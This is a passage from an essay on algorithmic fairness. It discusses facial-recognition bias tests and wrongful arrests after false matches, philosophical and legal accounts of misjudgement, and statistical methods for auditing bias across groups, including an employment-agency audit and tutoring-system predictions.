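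A false match puts an innocent person in the gallery at risk, rather than the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated which groups the top-ranked candidates would come from when the right person was not in the gallery. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no score threshold, each group made up between 13% and 20% of these wrong candidates (an even split would be 17%). With a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% and white men 4%.

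The laboratory then adjusted the mix of searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Black women's share of the wrong candidates at the 0.70 threshold fell from 37% to 9% because police arrest few of them, but this was still well above their share of arrests, about 1%. Asian men were 7% of the arrests and 27% of the wrong candidates, while white men were 69% and 29%. These shares would be different in the real database, which doesn't have equal numbers from each group, but they support the laboratory's conclusion that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias.

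The test was also easier than police work because the photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the real database is about a hundred times larger. At 0.70, about one search in three overall returned a false match. If false matches were spread evenly, that would imply a rate of about 2 in a million comparisons, or about 40 false candidates per search in a database of 19 million photographs.

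Newer software may be less biased. The Home Office has chosen a replacement made by Idemia, and its other *Summary* (2025) reports that this software has accurate settings with no significant variation between groups. Sims describes a similar result from 2023 for the software used by police in London and South Wales. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports a test of Apollo 4, a system that scans live video for people on a watchlist. The differences between groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds.

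These results are encouraging, but a few hundred volunteers are not enough to rule out small differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software returned a false candidate in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white people. The laboratory considered the differences at that setting too small to test for significance, but they might be larger in a gallery a hundred times the size.

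### A "93% match" in Florida

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police eventually arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The following account comes from his lawsuit, so these are allegations, not a court's findings.

An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. In the pictures, the suspect's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, apparently with these pictures, and told the investigator that they showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes that the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates there were, what they scored, or how poor the pictures were.

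The investigator phoned Dillon, who denied everything. He said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence plate cameras found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The restaurant's manager had also described the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lives 300 miles away.

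Another officer then showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. The investigator's warrant application included the 93% figure and the manager's identification. It left out the phone call, the licence plate search, the suspect's regular visits and the distance to Dillon's home. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped all charges 59 days after the arrest.

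The manager's identification added little independent evidence because it largely repeated the result of the search. The software had picked Dillon out of a huge gallery because his photograph resembled the culprit's. The police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble their candidate, so the people in them will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may be especially likely to choose the innocent lookalike.

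Nothing in the case suggests that group differences in accuracy played a part. Police described the man in the footage as white, and the ACLU blames the poor image quality and the investigation. White people and people over 41 had the lowest false positive rates in the British test, although it tested different software.

The ACLU also describes a similar case in the area, in which the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft after another false match and a line-up. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reports on a 38-year-old man whom the same office wrongly accused.

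### A name from a mailing list

People can also pass on a match without saying how it was produced. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma. In 2019 and 2020, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

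The bank investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation, so the unexplained search result now looked like a finding by another police force.

Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also failed to follow up a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. Williams was in jail for six months before the last charges were dropped, and she lost her job.

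Williams is white, so her case is not evidence of racial bias in the software. White women had higher false positive rates than white men in the British test, but nobody has said which software produced her name, so there is no way to tell whether a similar difference mattered here.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, also spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for her arrest. She alleges that they treated a face match as sufficient grounds without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). This allegation also concerns the investigation rather than the software's accuracy for a particular group.

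### The Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran a face search on a still from the security camera. The newsletter article *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) gives details from the resulting lawsuit. The search returned an old police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one result was wrong. The detective settled on Osorio, for reasons not given in the lawsuit, and allegedly did nothing more to check.

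Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

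The judge denied the detective qualified immunity, a legal protection for officials who have not violated a clearly established right, at this stage of the case. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not settle what happened. The detective denies wrongdoing.

A group difference in accuracy is a more plausible explanation here than in Dillon's case, because Osorio and the suspect are apparently both Black. In the British test at 0.70, searches for Black men returned a false candidate about three times as often as searches for white men. But there is no published error rate for the search in Florence, and the lawsuit alleges that the two men had different hair, head shapes and facial features. If so, a careful look at the photographs might have prevented the arrest.

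### Deference to the match

In several other cases, officers also seem to have trusted the match over visible evidence. Yu and Wessler mention Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos that the suspect did not have, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In the case of Nijeer Parks, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

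Automation bias is a natural explanation, particularly when the software gives an exact-looking number. Dillon recalls the investigator saying he had looked at the footage and was convinced. The investigator had just received a "93% match" and may therefore have sincerely believed he saw the resemblance for himself. The ACLU adds that professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, but cites no study for this figure.

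We can't tell from these cases how often officers defer to the software, because a false candidate whom an officer rejects rarely makes the news. Many of the searches that British police run every month presumably return only wrong people, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any match. DIGIT quotes the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners as saying there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, though this was "more by luck than design". Detectives also fixed on the wrong suspect long before they had face recognition, so some of these mistakes may have little to do with trust in the software.

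Written rules against relying on a match did not prevent the arrests in Florida and Kentucky. The Florence police department's policy treats a match only as a lead. The Jacksonville Beach policy told officers to make their own "identity determination" without explaining how, and an officer could easily think a line-up was enough. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had supplied the "93% match", has said that if an officer brought him only a face match as grounds for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

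### Race and the known arrests

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. Yu and Wessler, who counted 14 cases earlier that year, say that most of the victims were Black but that Williams and several others were white.

One possible reason for this pattern is that the software is less accurate for Black people. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, or have more photographs of Black people in their galleries. Lawyers and journalists find only some of the cases, and those may not be typical. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran for each group and how many of those led to an innocent person, but the lists of known arrests contain neither number.

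The British figures suggest that about two-thirds of the false results for Black men at a threshold of 0.70 would not have occurred if their false positive rate had been as low as white men's. If American software behaved the same way, this disparity would account for many false leads about Black men, though nobody could tell which ones.

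## What is wrong with misjudging a person

No classifier is right about everyone, so a refused loan or a false match does not by itself show that anyone has wronged the person. Suppose Nadia would repay a loan, but people in her position repay only 55% of the time, and the lender accepts only applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 60%. If the lender refuses her, it has made a mistake but judged the odds correctly. If people in her position repay 80% of the time and the lender gives her a score of 58%, it has also got the odds wrong.

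*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) defines this error as ε = π̂ − π, where π̂ is the score and π is the true probability. For Nadia, ε is −22 percentage points. The paper holds the developer responsible for ε, but not for the uncertainty that remains even when the score is right. The paper is about UK law, but the distinction is just as useful in ethics. It is also demanding, because π depends on everything that matters to repayment, including facts the lender never asked about.

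Nadia might complain that the lender treated her worse than it treated salaried applicants. She might also complain that it judged her on grounds that do not fit her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces this distinction to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who separated what people are due in comparison with others from what they are due regardless of how others fare. If the lender's scores were equally bad for everyone, Nadia would have only the second complaint.

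### Judging people by generalisations

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine an electricity company that demands a €1,000 deposit from people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. The company does this because 5% of such customers disappear without paying their debts. Alice fits the description but has never missed a payment.

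Any prediction about a person relies on how similar people have behaved, so the company could not have avoided generalising by judging Alice as an individual. Even if it had looked up her own payment record, it would have been assuming that people who have always paid usually go on paying. A loan officer who interviews Nadia and finds her trustworthy is also generalising, probably from fewer cases than the classifier.

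Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower claim. Benjamin Eidelson allows generalisations about groups as long as the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set them apart. This explains why Alice's payment record seems a fairer basis for a decision than her postcode, and why it matters that the lender never asked about Nadia's ten years of rent. Frederick Schauer replies that ignoring differences between people sometimes serves equality. Airports, for example, screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something dangerous.

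Demanding ever more individual detail also has drawbacks. The lender would have to ask more private questions, and it would have fewer similar borrowers to compare Nadia with.

Nadia's complaint is still better than Alice's. The generalisation about Alice's group is true, since 5% of them do default. The lender based the one it applied to Nadia mostly on salaried people, and it is false of traders. "All judgement generalises" is a good defence of using true generalisations, but not of applying one to people it does not describe.

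Some false generalisations are accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a bank whose data include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so the classifier gives a lower score to the next applicant named Jamila. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, but can become one when every lender uses the same product or data and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. That seems right about the size of the harm, but a Jamila refused by only one bank can still complain that her name has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

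### Unequal risks of error

Requiring equal error rates across groups is one way to make the comparative complaint precise. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) argue in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

The first counterexample comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden. His version concerns criminal convictions, but the same numbers work for loans. Two rooms each hold 20 applicants, and every score is exactly right. In the first room, ten people have a 90% chance of repaying and ten have a 10% chance. In the second, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The lender accepts everyone above 50%. On average, ten people in each room would repay, but the lender refuses one of those ten in the first room and four in the second. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, yet nobody has a complaint about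 their room, because moving to the other one would not change their score.

This example may seem too artificial because rooms are not social groups. Di Bello and colleagues add one from Fabian Beigang, in which courts treat youth as evidence of guilt. If Christians are younger than Muslims in one county and older in another, the same system will wrongly convict more Christians in the first and more Muslims in the second. It would be odd to call the system biased against both religions.

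Equal error rates can also conceal bias. Suppose a jury convicts white defendants when the evidence scores above 50 out of 100, and Black defendants when it scores above 30. Of 100 innocent white defendants, 10 score above 50. Suppose also that prosecutors charge Black people on weaker evidence, so there are 200 innocent Black defendants, of whom 20 score above 30. The jury wrongly convicts 10% of each group, but it would convict an innocent Black defendant who scores 40 and acquit an innocent white defendant with the same score.

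Di Bello and colleagues conclude that people should not face a higher risk of error because of a protected or socially important characteristic. In symbols,

Pr(convicted | do(innocent), do(group = g)) = r for every group g

where r is a risk of wrongful conviction that does not depend on the group. The term "do" means setting a value and letting its effects follow, instead of just observing it. So an innocent person's risk of conviction should stay the same if we changed their group, and everything that follows from it, while keeping them innocent. The two rooms pass this test and the jury fails it. The restriction to socially important characteristics matters, because a size 10 footprint at a burglary puts innocent people with size 10 feet at greater risk, and that isn't unfair.

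Nadia can use this principle if being a trader counts as socially important. Traders have no payslips, which lowers their scores, so her occupation raises her risk of refusal even though she would repay. The principle is harder to apply to race. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that race is partly made up of social circumstances, such as where people live and how others treat them, so it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's race while the rest of their life stays the same.

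Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonable losses for advantaged groups. In the earlier example with three score bands, accepting traders in the middle band would cut their error rate from 38% to 14% and leave the rate for salaried applicants at 16.7%. If traders are a disadvantaged group and the lender may lawfully use occupation, the old rule is therefore unfair on their view. The answer is less clear if the lender must use one rule for everybody, because the improvement for traders would then nearly double the error rate for salaried applicants.

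A group's error rate can support one person's complaint but can't prove it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that no statistic alone can show that somebody was treated unfairly because of their group. Nadia is a trader, a woman and a tenant, and the figures for one of those groups may suggest unfair treatment while the figures for another do not.

### Carrying an old injustice forward

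An accurate score can also seem unfair. If discrimination has kept a family poor, a lender may correctly predict that its members are more likely to default. Hellman argues that the lender has a moral reason not to act on the prediction, because doing so would compound the earlier injustice. Other reasons can outweigh this one. If earlier refusals were unjust, thin credit files are a good example of compounding, because each refusal makes the next more likely.

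In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) argue that the objection to compounding injustice applies too broadly. They compare two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses evenly spaced cameras to respond to violent crimes that people have just reported. Segregation and underinvestment helped concentrate crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems expose innocent residents there to more stops and searches. Both therefore compound injustice, but only the first seems clearly unfair.

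Loi and colleagues instead consider whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who was at the scene. Old crime records would often no longer be informative, because crime would be spread more evenly, although they would still be useful around a busy station that attracts pickpockets. Where evidence fails this test, they recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrict people.

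Hellman could reply that the cameras do compound injustice, but that the need to respond to a violent crime outweighs this. That reply would weaken the objection, though the test helps explain why the two cases feel different. Condemning Nadia's refusal requires neither account. Both are mainly about evidence that is accurate because the world is unjust, whereas scores like hers are inaccurate for traders.

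### Wronging someone as a knower

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) explains the two forms she identified. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes listeners give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women struggled to explain what was wrong, and others dismissed their discomfort as an overreaction to flirting.

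Testimonial injustice can arise when an official trusts a score more than the person it describes. Some courts use risk scores in bail decisions, and developers often base these scores on arrest records because they cannot observe crime directly. If police patrol one group more heavily, its members will get inflated scores, and a judge may then discount what a defendant from that group says about his own life. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) lists this automation of testimonial prejudice among several sources of epistemic injustice.

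Miragoli imagines Negasi, an Ethiopian asylum seeker with a true story and the right credentials, whose application an automated system rejects. The system cannot interpret Negasi's vocabulary and expressions, or how trauma affects the way people tell their stories, and its training data contain the prejudice that Black people are less truthful. Miragoli calls the result "testimonial spurning". The system registers Negasi's words as an asylum request, but they do not have the effect they should have had.

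Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice resembles the problem of missing categories. A face classifier with only two sexes has no correct answer for a non-binary person, and Nadia's form has no place for her savings club. The match is imperfect, because Nadia and her neighbours understand savings clubs well. Miragoli cites a similar criticism of Fricker by Rebecca Mason, who points out that a gap in the dominant group's concepts need not be a gap in everybody's.

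Edenberg and Wood are more concerned with how systems portray groups. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas. Translation software has changed "she is a doctor" to "he is a doctor" when translating the sentence into a language without gendered pronouns and back. Edenberg and Wood argue that many such outputs are epistemic injustices because they reinforce the assumptions through which people interpret one another. On this view, correcting one label or pronoun does not remove the underlying prejudice.

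The main difficulty is that Fricker's testimonial injustice depends on a listener's prejudice, and a classifier has no beliefs. Miragoli accepts a looser notion of prejudice, based on structural flaws rather than attitudes. But if that notion is too loose, every wrongful refusal becomes an epistemic injustice and the term adds little. *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies* (2022) accepts that some harms to people's standing as knowers are not unjust. Robert Dillon's denials, for example, counted for less than a face match, but nothing suggests that the investigator was prejudiced against people like him.

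The idea is most useful when a person knows something relevant and has no effective way to convey it. Nadia is in that position if she can't tell the lender about her rent and savings, but not if her score is unreliable only because the lender has seen four traders. In the first case, a better score would not fully answer her complaint if the lender still had no interest in what she could tell it.

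### Whether ignorance excuses

A developer who did not know that a classifier failed for traders may deserve less blame than one who knew. Nadia would still have a claim to a correct decision from the lender, even if nobody were to blame for the wrong one. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for people who had good reason to check and could easily have found out.

We can reasonably expect more checking when the check is easier, a mistake would do more harm or the problem is more foreseeable. Counting the traders in a dataset takes a few minutes, and developers have known for years that small groups often get worse results, so a lender that never counts them has little excuse. A small charity that buys a classifier and cannot inspect its training data has a better excuse, although it could still ask the seller for results by group. The British police forces that lobbied for a system they knew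 was biased cannot claim ignorance.

Errors caused by missing examples can be less excusable than errors caused by false labels. Missing examples are often easy to notice, while false labels can survive careful testing if the clerks who produced them also labelled the test data. Even a conscientious developer might therefore miss a labelling error that does great damage, whereas a developer who overlooks an obvious gap in the data has been careless.

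Miragoli also doubts that this kind of ignorance is innocent. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Mills, he describes it as "white ignorance", which is systematic, helps to sustain oppression and resists correction. In lending, for example, it can resist correction even if nobody intends it to. A lender that refuses good traders never sees them repay, so its records contain no evidence that it misjudged them. The lender should not be reassured by this lack of evidence, because its own refusals caused it.

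### The fit with discrimination law

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means putting a protected group at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule, without an objective justification. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact.

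A group that merely receives more wrong predictions is hard to place in these categories. Suppose the traders in the three-band example all belong to an ethnic minority. The lender applies one rule to everybody and does not record ethnicity, so direct discrimination is hard to prove. A claim of indirect discrimination would probably start with the acceptance rates, which are 30% for traders and 33% for salaried applicants. The serious disadvantage appears only among creditworthy applicants, where the lender refuses 56% of the traders and 31% of the others. To prove this disadvantage, a claimant would have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

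The difference in acceptance rates may be too small to support a case. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met an employment condition, and the EU's Court of Justice did not think this showed, on its face, that considerably fewer women could meet it. The ratio between the loan acceptance rates is 0.9, almost the same as in that case. This would also satisfy the American four-fifths rule, an employment guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that the guideline is not a rigid legal test.

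Even a claimant who shows a disadvantage may lose if the lender can justify its rule. Weerts and colleagues note that a court might accept a classifier's accuracy on test data as a justification, although that accuracy means little if the labels are biased. Many groups have no protection at all, because EU law on goods and services covers sex and ethnicity but not income or occupation.

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) concludes that European non-discrimination law does not address incorrect predictions as such. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add, however, that minorities may suffer such predictions more often, so incorrect prediction and discrimination overlap. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a student's complaint that exam software often failed to detect her face, apparently because of her dark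 skin. Weerts and colleagues describe the institute's interim ruling, which found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination and left the university to prove otherwise.

Sargeant and Magnusson propose comparing the average error in the odds, ε, between groups with the same legitimate features. This comparison would fit Nadia's complaint much better than acceptance rates do, but nobody observes the true odds directly. They also expect UK courts to examine what a developer did to test for and reduce such errors, even though intent is irrelevant.

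The main European definitions of discrimination come from directives adopted between 2000 and 2006, and the EU AI Act adds separate duties about data. American claimants may also find it harder to prove causation. Sargeant and Magnusson note that scholars see a higher standard of causation in American law, citing the "robust causality requirement" from the Supreme Court case *Inclusive Communities*. UK courts have been more flexible about what counts as a causal link.

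## Measuring the bias across groups and for single persons

Auditors cannot know the true odds, so they compare things they can count, such as how often a classifier is wrong about traders and about salaried people. A classifier with good figures for both groups can still be badly wrong about Nadia, so researchers have also proposed tests for individuals.

### Measures for groups

The most common measure is the gap between groups' error rates. If FPR_g and FNR_g are the false positive and false negative rates in group g, the largest gaps between any two groups are

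Δ_FPR = max FPR_g − min FPR_g

Δ_FNR = max FNR_g − min FNR_g

A classifier satisfies "equalized odds" if the gaps between groups in false negative rates and false positive rates are both zero. Singh and Castillo (2026), who study risk scores for Catalan prisoners in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, summarise the two gaps by taking the larger one. In the loan example with three score bands, the gap in false negative rates is nearly 26 percentage points, to the traders' disadvantage. Among applicants who won't pay, the lender wrongly accepts 5.9% of the salaried applicants and 7.9% of the traders, so the gap in false positive rates is only 2 points.

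A lender could close these gaps by treating salaried applicants worse, which would help nobody. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reward this:

A_worst = min A_g

where A_g is the share of correct decisions in group g. In the loan example it is 62%, the accuracy for traders, compared with 81% overall.

Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

Pr(Y = 1 | score = s, group = g) = s for every score s and group g

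The middle band fails this test, because the pooled score is 36% and 80% of the traders in that band repay.

A classifier usually can't do well on every measure of bias. Suppose it accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, so the error rates are equal. If half of group A would repay, 80% of the accepted people in A will do so. If only a fifth of group B would repay, 50% of the accepted people in B will. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ. An auditor therefore has to decide which mistake matters most before looking at the results.

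Data coverage concerns the training data and doesn't require a classifier at all. For a combination of attributes q, such as "female, trader, under 30", it is the number of people in the data who match:

cov(q) = number of records with all the attributes in q

A combination of attribute values counts as covered if the number of records with that combination exceeds a threshold k. Shahbazi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 records. They contrast coverage with the representation rate, which requires the ratio of group sizes, n_i/n_j, to be at least τ for every pair of groups. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women, τ = 0.8 requires about 445 women, while k = 100 requires only 101.

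The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and two marital statuses give 16 full combinations. Counting groups that leave some attributes open, such as all married women, brings the total to 44. A lender with 600 records would have an average of about 37 records per full combination, and some combinations would have almost none.

A shortage of records doesn't always cause errors. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers had to decide whether points lay inside or outside the outline of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around one ear, the classifiers drew the outline straight across the gap and missed 54% of the cat's points in that region, compared with under 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4 percentage points. A low count is therefore a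 reason to test a group separately, especially if its members have scores near the threshold.

### Small groups and chance

An error rate measured on a sample of n people has a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

where e is the observed rate. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of 50 traders, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 17%. With 5,000 traders the margin is 0.8 points. A gap between two groups is harder still to measure, because both rates are uncertain. With 50 people in each group and a 10% error rate in both, the margin for the difference is almost 12 points.

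This formula doesn't work for very small groups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on ten people, it gives a margin of zero, as though ten people were enough to prove the classifier perfect. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the test data, has the same problem, since every new sample will also contain ten correct results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For accuracy, the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval, which still gives a margin when there are no mistakes. For ten people and no mistakes, it gives an error rate between 0% and 28%.

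A test may find no significant gap because it included too few people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes. Its method detected the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper recommends describing a small group without a significant gap as "unresolved". If there is reason to suspect harm, auditors should look at other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply it. This advice seems right, and it matters most for the groups that representation bias is most likely to affect.

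Chance can also create gaps between groups. Suppose an auditor tests 40 separate groups of 50 people, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. The probability that at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more is about 63%. The worst group in a long list will therefore usually look worse than it is, and an auditor should test that group again with new people before drawing conclusions.

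### Failures where groups overlap

Equal error rates for broad groups can hide large differences between the smaller groups inside them. Suppose a lender considers 400 creditworthy people and wrongly refuses 120 of them:

| Wrongly refused | Traders | Salaried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Men | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

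The false negative rate is 30% for women, men, traders and salaried people alike. But it is 50% for female traders, like Nadia, and 10% for male traders. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

The hidden group can be defined by a mix of demographic and other attributes. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested programs that classify faces as male or female, and grouped the faces by race and age combined with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. On one collection of photographs, a standard network classified 92.34% of all faces correctly, compared with 86.59% under very bright lighting, the worst single visual condition, and 65.91% for the worst combination of personal and visual attributes.

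The paper excludes groups below a minimum size, but it doesn't give that size or the number of photographs in the worst group. That group's accuracy of 65.91% would match 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group did have 44 photographs, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and picking the worst of many groups would have exaggerated the drop in accuracy. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 26-point drop.

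Aslam and colleagues found this group by checking every combination and ranking the results, which is practical only if the auditor has plenty of labelled test data. An outside auditor may only be able to submit cases to the system and see its answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026) designed a method for this situation in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. The auditor starts with a pool of realistic cases, submits some of them, and uses the answers to choose which to submit next. The aim is to estimate

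μ = max (E[h(X) | group i] − E[h(X) | group j])

where h(X) is the system's output and the maximum is over all pairs of groups. The method also identifies the kinds of cases in which the difference is large. Since μ compares outputs and not errors, the auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid, but can't tell from μ alone whether the favoured group deserved its better results. Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that deliberately changes some of its answers during the audit to hide a disparity.

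### An employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, finds candidates for employers. An analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, enters them into the commercial platform TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process in *Applied and Filtered*, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

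The audit divided the process into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy to the final choice. For the stages with usable data, it compared groups by the ratio of their selection rates, using the American four-fifths rule as a warning sign. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. The shortlists were less equal:

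| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men, the widest gap in any age group. The process also matched women with lower-paid vacancies than it did men in 15 of 20 sectors. The data included no one over 55, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The audit could not establish whether the service had not reached them or somebody had removed them from the data.

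Galdón-Clavell presents the equal hiring figures as an average that hides inequality. That is partly true, but the figures also come from a later stage than shortlisting. In 2017 the shortlisting gap between all women and all men was 6.5 percentage points, so an auditor who checked that year's shortlists would have seen it without breaking the data down by salary or age. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically record what happens after shortlisting, so its hiring figures are probably incomplete. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points, but the overall shortlisting rate had halved from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same.

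The salary comparison must have left out many records that had no salary, because men's shortlisting rate was below 9.5% in every salary band but 11.89% overall. The significance tests treat records as independent, although one candidate can appear in many records, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. There were only 285 records for non-binary candidates, and about ten led to a shortlist, compared with 34 if the men's rate had applied.

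A more basic limitation is that the data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the audit could measure who was selected but not who was misjudged. It also could not separate the effect of TalentClue's software from the analysts' choices, because TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age and nobody recorded whether they did. An audit of only the software or only the analysts would have missed this.

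### A tutoring system that predicts answers

Adaptive learning programs use knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether they will get the next question right. If the prediction is too low, the program may make a student practise something they already know. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of neural network on two datasets. The larger, from the Eedi mathematics platform, has 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students. The other has about 167,000 assessment results from the Open University in Britain.

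They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. As a classifier's threshold falls, it finds more of the true positives but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second, and the AUC is the area under it. The measure, called ABROCA, is the area between the curves of two groups:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_1(t) − ROC_2(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

where t is the false positive rate. It is zero if the curves are identical. Subtracting one AUC from the other can miss a difference, because the curves may cross and the areas on either side cancel out.

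On Eedi, all four networks predicted answers less well for poorer students, defined as those eligible for free school meals or related funding. ABROCA was between 0.018 and 0.023, and the AUC was about two percentage points lower for these students. The researchers shuffled the group labels among students 200 times and never got a difference as large. The differences between the sexes on Eedi were tiny.

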